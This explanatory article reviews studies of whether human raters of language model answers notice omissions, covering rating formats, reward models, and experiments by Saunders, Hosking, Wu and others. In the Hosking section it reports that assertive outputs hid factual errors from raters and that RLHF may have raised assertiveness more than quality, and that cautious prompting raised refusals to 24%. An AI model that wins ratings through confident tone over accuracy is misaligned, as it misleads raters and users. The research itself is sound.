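# Do human raters of language model answers notice what is missing?

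## What counts as an omission, and how are model answers rated?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to requests in ordinary language. Its developers depend on raters, who are people who read the answers and judge them. A rater may be a crowd worker, a company-trained labeler, or an expert such as a physician or a lawyer. Developers use raters' judgments to train models further and to compare them.

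A rater can doubt or look up a false statement in an answer, but nothing in the text shows that a warning is missing, and the answer may read well without it. If raters overlook such omissions, or notice them but don't mind, developers are training and ranking models on ratings that barely reflect them.

*Dont ignore omissions!* (Reiter, 2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues of language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. In 23% of the cases, the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those responses were harmful because they left something out.

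### How raters record their judgments

In the simplest method, a rater reads a request and one answer, then scores the answer's overall quality and sometimes separate qualities too. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset of rated answers, about 200 raters in the United States scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 such comparisons from over 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair. Each person marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or rejected both, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the internet but could not use a language model.

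Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments on each pair that agreed most closely and averaged them. If one rater in five spots a missing warning and strongly prefers the other answer, while the other four see nothing wrong, this procedure discards the judgment of the rater who spotted it. The filter is useful because it also removes careless raters' judgments, and agreement in the finished dataset is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But high agreement isn't evidence that raters noticed omissions, because they would agree just as closely if they all missed the same one.

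A third method is to have raters mark each error and label its type, as professional assessors of translations do. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) has separate codes for incomplete and incorrect answers to questions about research papers, and an answer with both faults gets both codes. Labeling takes more work than choosing the better answer, but it records the reason for the judgment.

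Raters' scores and comparisons affect a language model through a second model. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this approach for InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. OpenAI took requests that customers had sent to an earlier model and hired about 40 labelers to rate answers to them. It then used the ratings to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and outputs a number predicting how much raters would like the answer. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the last stage, the reward model takes the raters' place and scores far more answers than they could read, so it is unlikely to penalize anything they consistently overlooked.

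Public rankings of models use similar data. On leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the operators compute each model's rank from its wins and losses.

### Four versions of one answer

Suppose an adult asks, "How much paracetamol can I take for a headache, and how long should I wait between doses?" Here are four invented answers.

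| Version | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | Take one or two 500 mg tablets. Wait at least four hours before the next dose, and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. | None, for the moment |
| B | Take one or two 500 mg tablets, and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. | Part of the question goes unanswered |
| C | Take one or two 500 mg tablets. Wait at least four hours before the next dose. | Missing caveat |
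| D | Take one or two 500 mg tablets. Wait at least four hours before the next dose, and take no more than sixteen tablets in 24 hours. | Commission error |

An omission is information that an answer needs to be adequate but leaves out. B and C each have one, so both are incomplete. A missing caveat is an omission of a limit, condition, risk or uncertainty that qualifies a statement in the answer. C has a missing caveat because it leaves out a limit on its advice. A commission error is a false or unsupported statement. D leaves nothing out but has a commission error, because its daily maximum is false.

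Every sentence in C is true, so a line-by-line fact-check would find no errors. Yet someone following C could take two tablets every four hours, day and night, or twelve a day, which is 50% more than the limit. A rater can find the omission in B by rereading the request, which mentions the wait between doses. The request doesn't mention a daily maximum, so a rater would notice that C leaves it out only if they already knew there was one.

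### Omitted by what standard?

The table lists no fault for A, but a pharmacist might say it should warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and that people with liver disease or a low body weight may need a smaller dose. Whether leaving these warnings out counts as an omission depends on a standard for what the answer should include, which can't be determined from A's wording. Researchers have used three such standards.

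One standard for judging omissions is a source text. When a model summarizes a medical consultation, for example, the transcript shows what the patient said. Reiter gives the case of a patient who tells the doctor about feeling hot all the time. A summary that leaves this out could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Checking a translation is fairly mechanical because nearly everything in the source should reappear, but a summary is supposed to leave things out, so someone has to decide which parts of the source were important.

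Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, extend this approach to open questions. They consider it practically impossible to fix the set of facts that an answer should contain, so they measure completeness against a chosen collection of texts, which they assume to hold all the key information. In one version of their method, software breaks the texts into single statements, drops those irrelevant to the question, and checks which of the rest the answer covers. The score is the fraction covered. If the texts yield the three statements in version A, then B and C both score two thirds. The formula doesn't account for danger, so leaving out the overdose limit lowers the score exactly as much as leaving out the wait.

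Raters can check an answer against a list, written in advance, of the facts a good answer contains, instead of against the source. This is quick and repeatable, but if the list omits a fact, an answer that omits it too will pass. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether language models could find such gaps in answer keys. When a key was missing two valid items, the models recovered them only 10 to 15% of the time. On complete keys, they still proposed about one needless addition each. On one type of key, one model caught wrongly included items at well above its false-alarm rate, but caught missing items at a rate indistinguishable from that false-alarm rate. People who write lists may do better than these models did.

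The remaining standard is an expert's knowledge, and for many everyday requests it is the only one available. A physician can see that a particular patient needed a particular warning, which no general list would have included. But because this standard is unwritten, two physicians may disagree about what version A should have said, and an omission that neither thinks of will not appear in the results. A study's figure for the share of omissions that raters missed therefore depends on who decided what counted as an omission.

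### Three ways a rating can ignore a gap

Suppose a rater gives versions A and C the same score, four out of five. The rater did not mark C down for the missing limit, but we cannot tell why from the scores alone.

The rater may not have noticed the omission. To test this, a researcher needs answers with known gaps to measure the detection rate, the share of those gaps that raters find. The researcher also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that raters wrongly flag as flawed, because a rater who writes "could say more" under every answer would catch every gap without distinguishing incomplete answers from sound ones.

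The rater may also have noticed the gap and not cared much. The missing limit may have seemed too obvious to mention, or the clarity of the answer may have made up for it. A flaw's weight is how much it lowers the overall rating once the rater has noticed it. To measure weight, researchers need to know that the rater noticed the flaw, so they might ask raters to list the gaps before scoring or point the gap out to them. A drop in the average score is not enough, because it doesn't show how many raters noticed. The average falls by one point if half the raters notice a gap and each takes off two points, or if all of them notice and each takes off one. Better training in what to look for might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

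A rater may also notice an omission and care about it, but have nowhere on the form to record it. The evidence for this is in the rating form and its instructions; a proper test would have raters score the same answers on two different forms. None of the five scores in *HelpSteer* is specifically for missing content. The analysis of raters' written reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a later dataset in the same series, treats "correctness or completeness" as one topic, so it counts complaints about false statements together with complaints about missing content. Raters could still have lowered the helpfulness score for an omission, but nobody can tell afterwards that this was the reason.

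Free comments can reveal complaints about omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, 10 experts assessed answers before seeing the paper's error codes, and all 10 mentioned some kind of incompleteness. This shows that experts think about gaps without being prompted, but not how many they overlooked.

### Why raters might overlook what is absent

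Psychologists have long known that people and animals learn more easily from a present cue than from an absent one, which they call the feature-positive effect. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, trained pigeons to peck at a green key. For some birds, food was available when a small white square appeared on the key, and for others, when the square disappeared, which was an equally informative signal. In one pair of groups, all seven birds that had to learn from the appearance were making at least 90% of their pecks at the right time by the fourth day, compared with one of the seven that had to learn from the disappearance. Humans also show the effect, but less consistently. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, reports a 1980 experiment in which adults took an average of 17.8 trials to discover a rule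 about a present symbol and 62.9 for an absent one. In Rassin's own test of 82 students, the average difference was small, and 20% of them did better with absent symbols. The task also matters. Eerland (2012), in *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making*, describes an experiment in which people who knew that a recognition test was coming detected deletions more readily than additions. The effect is a reason to suspect that raters overlook omissions, but these studies don't show that they do, because none of the participants was judging a language model's answer.

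A more recent experiment comes somewhat closer to the rater's situation. In *Making Absence Visible*, Ben Shoshan, Lanir and colleagues (2026) showed 100 people bar charts in which one country or region lacked categories that others had. When participants described how it compared with a world average, 31% of responses mentioned an absence. When they described how it compared with a few concrete examples, 50% did. When the researchers asked what seemed to be missing or notably minimal, the figures rose to 88% and 91% respectively.

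The jump is large, but people who do not mention an absence may still have noticed it. The second question also presupposed that something was missing, and something was missing from every chart, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The result does suggest that whether raters mention a gap depends partly on the question they are asked, which is a problem for any study that infers detection from overall scores.

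Little research addresses omissions directly. In February 2026 Reiter ran a quick keyword search of papers from two of the main conferences on language technology. For the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, he found 96 papers with "hallucination", the usual term for false statements by a model, and none with "omission". For EMNLP, the other conference, he found 64 and 1. In an archive of the field's papers up to early 2024, the ratio was about five to one. The search misses papers that use "recall", "coverage" or "comprehensiveness" instead, so the real gap is probably smaller than in these counts. But most work under those names measures what models leave out, and fewer people have studied whether human raters notice it.

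## How often do paid raters find what an answer leaves out?

To measure how often raters find omissions, researchers need answers with known gaps and raters who are looking for faults. For raters who aren't experts in the subject, the closest thing to such a test is a 2022 OpenAI experiment, in which labelers working alone found 27% of the flaws that other labelers had deliberately hidden in summaries. Some of those flaws were omissions and others were false statements, but the published results give a single rate for both. Two later studies asked people directly about missing information but had no list of the real gaps to check the replies against.

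### Summaries written to hide a flaw

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether criticisms written by a language model help people find faults. The labelers were contractors fluent in English, whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each labeler received a passage, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. The passages were stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words.

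The labeler had to write as many different critiques of the summary as possible, mark each one as minor, medium, major or critical, and sort it by type. "Coverage" critiques were about relevant information the summary left out, "accuracy" critiques were about incorrect information, and "coherence" critiques were about confusing or bad writing. The labeler also rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

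Each question had three summaries. A model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one as good as they could make it and one meant to mislead. The misleading summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take readers a long time to discover. It might contradict a hard-to-find part of the passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The labeler also recorded the flaw, which gave the researchers an answer key.

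One labeler examined each summary without help, and another was shown eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. This made six conditions, each with a different labeler who had not seen the passage before. The labelers had no time limit. Afterwards, the labelers who had written the misleading summaries checked whether the others had found the planted flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

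| Result | Labeler alone | Labeler with model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% (±5) | 45% (±5) |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which the labeler reported any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The margins are one standard error, so the 18-point gain on planted flaws is about two and a half times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. Working alone, labelers missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws, although finding flaws was their whole task. With help, they still missed more than half. But the writers had chosen flaws that were hard to spot, so the 27% that labelers found alone is probably too low an estimate for ordinary flaws.

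Nobody planted flaws in the model's own summaries, so there is no detection rate for them. Labelers who worked alone reported nothing wrong with 46% of these summaries, compared with 22% for labelers who had help. Labelers with help also gave ratings that were 0.7 points lower on average. They may have marked the summaries down for real flaws they noticed, or reading eight criticisms may have made them harsher in general. The second explanation seems somewhat less likely because the shares of valid critiques were nearly equal, so help did not lead labelers to report many more false problems. However, a valid critique can still be too trivial to justify a lower rating.

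### Did the labelers mostly miss omissions?

With help, labelers wrote more critiques of every type, and coverage critiques increased the most. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, so this result does not establish that people working alone overlook omissions more than other flaws. Suppose a labeler overlooks ten omissions and ten false statements, and the model points out six of the omissions and two of the false statements. If the labeler accepts all eight suggestions, they will report six more omissions and only two more false statements, though they overlooked ten of each.

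Many of the added critiques were also unimportant. The largest increase was in critiques that labelers marked as minor, although major and critical ones increased too. Saunders and colleagues concede that some critiques found with help were "nit-picky". One labeler faulted an honest summary about earthquake prediction for not mentioning a particular failed experiment. Every short summary leaves something out, so a labeler who wants another coverage critique can always find one.

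The instructions may also have made omissions harder to find. Labelers were supposed to read only as much of the passage as they needed to write their critiques. A labeler can check a statement in the summary by searching the passage for the relevant sentence, but can't notice that the summary lacks a fact from a paragraph they never read. In an earlier trial of the same task, labelers working alone spent just over six minutes on each answer, enough to read about 1,500 words at an ordinary speed. If the main experiment went at a similar pace, some labelers probably didn't finish the longer passages. They would then have missed omissions because they hadn't read the relevant text, which is a different problem from reading the whole passage and failing to notice what the summary left out.

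The paper prints ten randomly chosen examples of the planted flaws, from cases where every labeler given model critiques used at least one. Five of the flaws are omissions, four are false statements and one is a confusing claim. Two of the five omissions are blank answers to questions that the passage did answer, and the labelers spotted both. A detection rate that combines blank answers with subtle cuts is a poor measure of how often labelers notice either kind of omission.

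In two other examples, the writer made the misleading summary only by deleting a sentence from the honest one. One pair describes the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury. The honest summary ends by saying that the division handles almost 50 responsibilities. The misleading one leaves that sentence out, and its writer considered the omission a major flaw. Neither labeler who read the misleading summary mentioned the omission. One complained that a sentence about staff numbers was unnecessary, and the other that the summary confused the Treasury with its customs division.

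In the other pair, on religious prohibitions, the missing sentence was about a woman who lost her status as a convert for wearing pants and leaving her hair uncovered. The labeler working alone referred vaguely to rules about hair, while the labeler with help accepted a model critique that mentioned both the pants and the hair.

In both pairs, the shortened summary got the same rating as the full one. For the Treasury, labelers working alone gave both versions 6, and labelers with help gave both 5. For the religious prohibitions, labelers working alone gave both versions 5, and labelers with help gave both 4. Different people rated the two versions, and two pairs are far too few to generalize from. The sentence about 50 responsibilities also may not have been a major loss. OpenAI released the labelers' critiques and the writers' descriptions of the planted flaws, from which researchers could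 calculate separate detection rates for omissions and false statements.

### Grading how much is missing

Most raters give an overall judgment, but Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers grade completeness in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. The workers read a news article, a question about it and an answer, then labeled the answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all information. They also listed the article's sentences whose content the answer should have included, and explained their choice of label.

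The researchers started with 20 trusted workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and kept eight after four qualifying rounds. Five workers judged each answer, which produced about 12,600 judgments on 589 questions. These raters were probably more careful than those in a typical project, and they had the article in front of them to define what a complete answer was.

The workers did respond to large differences in completeness. They called 81% of GPT-4's answers complete, compared with 33% of those from Davinci, an older model not trained to follow instructions. But they often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement on whether an answer was complete was 0.328 by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 again means chance and 1 perfect agreement. Across all four labels, the correlation between workers' rankings was 0.325, where 1 would mean that they put the answers in the same order.

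Workers chose "complete" in 67% of judgments, so two people choosing at random at that rate would agree 56% of the time. A kappa of 0.328 means that real pairs agreed about 70% of the time, and that when one worker called an answer incomplete, a second did so only about 55% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The workers listed different sentences as missing. For an answer about why inflation would remain high, all five listed sentence 8 of the article, but eight other sentences appeared on only some of the lists. Four workers called the missing information major, and one called it minor. For an answer to "How long did it take to end?", no sentence appeared on all five lists, and one worker's list shared no sentences with three of the others.

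When one worker reports a gap and another doesn't, the second may have overlooked it or decided that it didn't matter. The lists don't show which happened, because a worker who considered an answer complete had no reason to list a sentence they thought unnecessary. Some workers were also stricter than others. On one model's answers, one worker chose "complete" 69% of the time and another 43%, although they may not have judged all the same answers.

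Workers sometimes used the completeness scale to record other faults. When asked how foreign powers were reacting to an election in Thailand, the model presented a candidate's own worries as the views of foreign powers. One worker called this answer correct and complete. Another noticed the mistake and chose "missing minor information", which recorded a false attribution as an omission.

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to real differences of opinion about how much an answer should include, and they have some evidence for this. An outside judge read 630 of the workers' explanations and found 87% of them plausible, which suggests the workers were paying attention and seldom invented gaps. But the judge assessed only what the workers had written and did not separately list the missing facts, so the study measures how consistently raters report omissions but not what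 share of omissions they find.

### Readers who already know the book

People who know a source well should more easily notice what a summary leaves out. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recently published novels for pleasure. Five models each summarized 26 of these books, reducing them from about 90,000 words on average to about 450. For each book, the reader checked the statements in all five summaries against the text, then commented on each summary as a whole. The instructions for these comments mentioned omissions, inaccuracies and too much emphasis on trivial plot points.

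The readers complained of omissions in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 84.6% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other three models in between. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries lacked an event that the reader considered important. For GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, 23% of summaries left out a crucial character.

Averaged over the five models, readers complained about omissions in 70% of summaries and about factual errors in 72%. People who know the source and have been told to consider omissions evidently report them about as often as false statements. Nobody knows how many of either there were, so these figures don't show whether readers found the same share of each. Kim and colleagues note that the readers did not identify every omission, and for that reason recorded only whether a summary had a given type of omission, not how many.

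A summary of this length has to leave out nearly everything in a novel. A complaint about an omission shows that the reader noticed the absence of something they thought important. A reader who doesn't complain may have forgotten the detail, overlooked its absence or thought it didn't matter. The method is also expensive. Each reader received $200 for about 11 hours of work on the five summaries of a book, which they had already read in their own time. Raters who compare chatbot answers on unfamiliar subjects don't have this preparation.

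### The missing deletion test

A more direct test would delete one important fact from a sound answer. The researcher would show some raters the full version and others the shortened one, then count how many in each group reported that fact as missing. The difference between the groups would show how much the deletion increased those reports.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used a similar design to test language models that check medical notes. They had no human raters, but they collected the published figures they could find on how often people detect omissions. These figures, all from clinicians, ranged from about 25% to 92%, but the tasks differed, and only some of the clinicians had the original document to compare with. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up no deletion test with non-expert raters.

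Such a test is hard to build. In the medical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so deleting one sentence often left the fact elsewhere in the note. They tried to remove a fact completely 126 times, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. An awkward join could alert raters to a deletion even if they didn't know what was missing. Facts would also be hard to remove from chatbot answers that repeat their main points in a closing summary.

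The test should also include answers with a planted false statement of similar importance. If raters missed most of those too, general inattention would explain the result just as well as a particular difficulty with noticing omissions. In the answer-key tests of *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, language models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors. Neither rate is known for crowd workers or trained labelers.

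## How much does missing information lower an overall rating?

A rater who notices missing information may lower the score a lot or not at all, and researchers seldom ask how much. They usually collect overall scores, have other people label the faults in the same answers, and estimate how much each fault lowered the score. The best-known study that used this method had no label for omissions, and two studies that did label missing information did not estimate its effect on ratings. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a 2026 competition, where assessors preferred the system whose reports covered slightly fewer of the required facts, at least when they had not first listed those facts.

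### Estimating weight from scores

The usual tool is regression, which fits an equation such as this one to the data:

overall score = b₀ + b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₖeₖ

Each e is 1 if an answer has a particular fault and 0 if it doesn't. The number b₀ is the expected score of an answer with no labeled faults, and each other b is the expected change in score when its fault is present and the other labels stay the same. If the b for false statements is −0.4, answers with a false statement score 0.4 points lower on average than answers without one that have the same other labels.

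Pairwise comparisons need logistic regression, which predicts the chance that an answer wins. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses it to compare human judges with language models, holding length and other features constant. Fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it raised an answer's chance of winning by about four percentage points less when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge than when humans were. Holding length constant makes the effect of completeness harder to measure, because adding a missing fact usually makes an answer longer, and part of the fact's benefit may be counted as an effect of length.

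"Weight" is also too strong a word for b, because the people who gave the overall scores may not have noticed the faults that other people labeled. Like any drop in an average score, b combines how many raters noticed a fault with how much they minded it. Unlabeled faults have no b of their own, and the b for a labeled fault includes the effect of anything unlabeled that tends to accompany it. If answers that leave out warnings are also badly organized, and nobody labeled the organization, the missing warnings will seem to lower the score more than they did.

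### Ten kinds of error, but no omissions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, applied this method to 900 outputs. The requests were to summarize a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. Four language models of the time wrote most of the outputs, and the rest were human-written texts from the same datasets. One group of crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to ten questions about it:

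- Is it harmful?
- Is it ungrammatical or misspelled?
- Does it go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call?
- Does it repeat itself?
- Does it refuse a reasonable request?
- Does it break a formatting or length requirement?
- Does it include irrelevant material?
- Is it factually wrong?
- Does it misrepresent information in the request?
- Does it contradict itself?

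Hosking and colleagues then predicted the scores from the errors using Lasso regression, which penalizes large coefficients so that weak predictors drop to zero. Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller weights, and they concluded that a single preference score is likely to hide these failures.

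The four error types that dropped out were also the rarest, each in under 1% of outputs, and the Lasso tends to drop rare errors. With the researchers' penalty and the formula that standard software uses, an error found in 1% of outputs would get zero weight unless it lowered the score by about a full point. Their zero weights therefore don't show that raters tolerate harmful or ungrammatical text.

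Refusal was also the easiest error to spot. Agreement between workers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters may have penalized refusals heavily and factual errors lightly because nearly all of them noticed the refusals but many missed the factual errors.

None of the ten questions is about missing information in general. The closest is the one about refusals, since a refusal leaves out the whole answer, but a recipe that lacks a step or a product description that lacks a safety warning could pass all ten. The workers who labeled errors could write about anything else that mattered to them in a text box, but the regression does not include those comments. This gap is a little surprising because the researchers drew some of their error types from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation. They cite his maxim of quantity as a reason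 to count repetition as an error. Under the same maxim, speakers should also be as informative as the situation requires, so an omission violates it too.

The attention checks in this experiment revealed another problem with labels. Workers sometimes saw an output that the same model had written for a different request. They correctly rated it below the output beside it more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such outputs more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. A bad overall impression apparently influenced the specific labels, and it could influence a label for completeness in the same way.

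### Errors that an assertive tone conceals

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs by giving the models hidden instructions to write cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language. They also included a baseline with no such instruction. Crowd workers again labeled errors and scored quality, this time for 1,500 outputs. The researchers labeled 300 of them themselves to estimate the true error rates.

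| Hidden instruction | Factually wrong, according to crowd workers | Factually wrong, according to the researchers | Inconsistent with request, according to crowd workers | Inconsistent with request, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

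These figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% under the cautious instruction. Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative outputs, although the researchers found more there than in the cautious or baseline ones. Even if every error the workers reported was real, they caught about 9% of the factual errors in authoritative outputs, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers' figures rest on only 50 to 60 outputs for each tone, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

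The workers who labeled errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and they still missed most of the factual errors. The people who only scored overall quality were not told to check and probably noticed even fewer. Factual errors therefore probably had a low weight in the first experiment at least partly because raters failed to detect them. The same may be true of omissions, but the experiment has no data on that.

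A third group of workers rated how assertive and how complex each output was. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Raters may like an assertive tone, or good answers may strike them as more assertive. Completeness could also explain some of the correlation, because the cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to state fewer facts. Raters who scored them low may have disliked the hedging or wanted the missing information. Separating these two explanations would require a label for omissions.

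The experiment also included Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. At any given quality score, its outputs were more assertive than those of Cohere's Command 52B, which had been fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised assertiveness more than quality. They call this evidence preliminary, which is fair because the two models differ in many ways besides the last stage of training.

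A minor finding by Hosking and colleagues bears more closely on omissions. Workers who labeled errors also gave an overall score afterwards, and for almost every error type, their scores were more closely related to the errors than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, where looking for an error makes raters give it more weight. Some of the difference may arise because the same workers gave both the labels and the scores, and would want them to be consistent. If the priming is real, though, how much a flaw affects the overall score depends partly on what raters were told to look for.

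### Two studies that labeled missing information

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label omissions directly. The questions were ambiguous, so a complete answer needed more than one fact. One question was when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. According to the accompanying passages, France began secretly shipping supplies in 1775 and signed a treaty of alliance in 1778, so an answer with only one of these dates is incomplete.

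The workers read a question, the passages and a model's answer. They marked any part of the answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any statement that was false or unsupported. They couldn't mark missing information in the answer itself, so they recorded it for the whole answer and marked the passage sentences that contained it. In a separate task, the same group of workers compared pairs of answers, taking into account all the errors they could find but not listing them.

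Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgment but did not use the labels to explain the preferences, so their study does not show how much missing information lowers an overall preference. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model picked the workers' preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers also agreed with one another more on the specific labels than on overall preferences, probably because a question about one fault leaves less room for personal judgment than a question about the whole answer. The completeness pairs may also have been easier, since workers had already found more missing from one answer in each pair.

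The researchers then trained one language model on the overall preferences and another on the three specific rewards together. The results give some indirect evidence about whether overall preferences reward completeness, but it points both ways. Measured by the completeness reward model, the starting model scored −0.053, the preference-trained model 0.101 and the model with specific rewards 0.139. Training on overall preferences thus achieved about 80% of the gain, although it never aimed at that score. Human judgments are less encouraging. On 200 test questions, workers compared the completeness of answers from the model with specific rewards against answers from the other two:

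| Compared with | More complete | Tie | Less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Preference-trained model | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

The model trained with specific rewards led the starting model by 11.5 percentage points and the preference-trained model by 10. If preference training had made answers nearly as complete as the specific rewards did, the second lead should have been much smaller than the first. The automatic score may have reflected something that usually accompanies completeness, such as length, or the workers may have missed real improvements.

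Overall, workers preferred the answer from the model with specific rewards in 61 cases (30.5%) and the answer from the preference-trained model in 49 (24.5%), and rated the rest as ties. This difference could be due to chance. The model with specific rewards also made fewer false and irrelevant statements, so even a clear preference for its answers would not have shown how much completeness contributed.

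Completeness also has to be balanced against relevance. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the completeness score rose from 0.266 to 0.742 on their development questions, but the answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. When they removed the completeness reward instead, the answers were concise and factual but left out relevant information, and the score fell to 0.123. A developer who trains on separate rewards has to set an explicit weight for each. Wu and colleagues used 0.3 for completeness, 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. A rater who gives one overall score also weighs these qualities against each other, but the score doesn't show how much each one counted.

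Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. An incomplete answer to a programming question can mean code that doesn't work. The researchers counted an answer as comprehensive if it addressed every part of the question and provided a complete solution, and 35% of ChatGPT's answers did not meet this standard. They also found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and unnecessary material in 77%, so at least 12% were both incomplete and padded.

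The categories used by Kabir and colleagues overlap in places. One question was how public, private and protected access differ in the programming language Java. ChatGPT defined several related concepts at length but never explained the difference. Leaving part of the question unanswered is an omission, but the researchers discuss it as a misunderstanding of the question, which they classify as a conceptual error. They also count incomplete code as incorrect. Some of the "errors" that raters missed or marked down in this study may therefore have been omissions.

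To learn how programmers judge such answers, the researchers recruited 12 people, most of them students. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer on a five-point scale, then chose between them. They could run the code and search the web, but could not look up the same question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant rated answers to about five questions in 20 minutes, which produced 56 pairs of ratings in total.

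| Quality | Human answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The two sources differed significantly on every measure except comprehensiveness. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time, and 10 of the 12 named correctness as the main reason. So they did not favor whichever source seemed more complete, but the two were almost equally complete, and the study had little chance of finding an effect of completeness on preference.

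The interviews suggest that an answer that looks complete can mislead raters. Participants failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time, and seven of them said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had made them believe an answer was right. But the answers they called comprehensive may not have been. Kabir and colleagues checked participants' judgments of correctness against their own labels, but did not check judgments of comprehensiveness. This part of the study used only eight questions, so such a check would have been weak evidence anyway.

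### Required facts and preferred reports

TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now measures completeness and human preference on the same texts. In one of its competitions, systems search a very large collection of web pages and write a report with citations in response to a detailed request. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes manual and automated checks on the evidence a system finds, its citations and the completeness of its response. To measure completeness, assessors or software list the facts a good report should contain, called "nuggets", and mark the most important as vital. A report's coverage is the share of these facts it includes.

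*RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for the 2026 competition. NIST's assessors also compared these systems' reports side by side with others. One system uses GLM-5, a model with publicly available weights, and the other uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) published the same measures for their own system in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*. Reports could be up to 1,024 words long. The assessors covered 17 requests in their first batch and 25 different ones in their second.

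| System | Vital facts covered, batch 1 | Preference rating, batch 1 | Vital facts covered, batch 2 | Preference rating, batch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 system | 85.3% | 1,213 | 55.0% | 1,049 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol system | 89.2% | 1,063 | 68.4% | 1,125 |
| DM-Lab system | 53.6% | 975 | 46.1% | 940 |

The preference ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which uses wins and losses to give each system a rating. The difference between two systems' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. If the ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, the GLM-5 system would win about 70% of direct comparisons with the GPT-5.6-Sol system in batch 1 and about 39% in batch 2.

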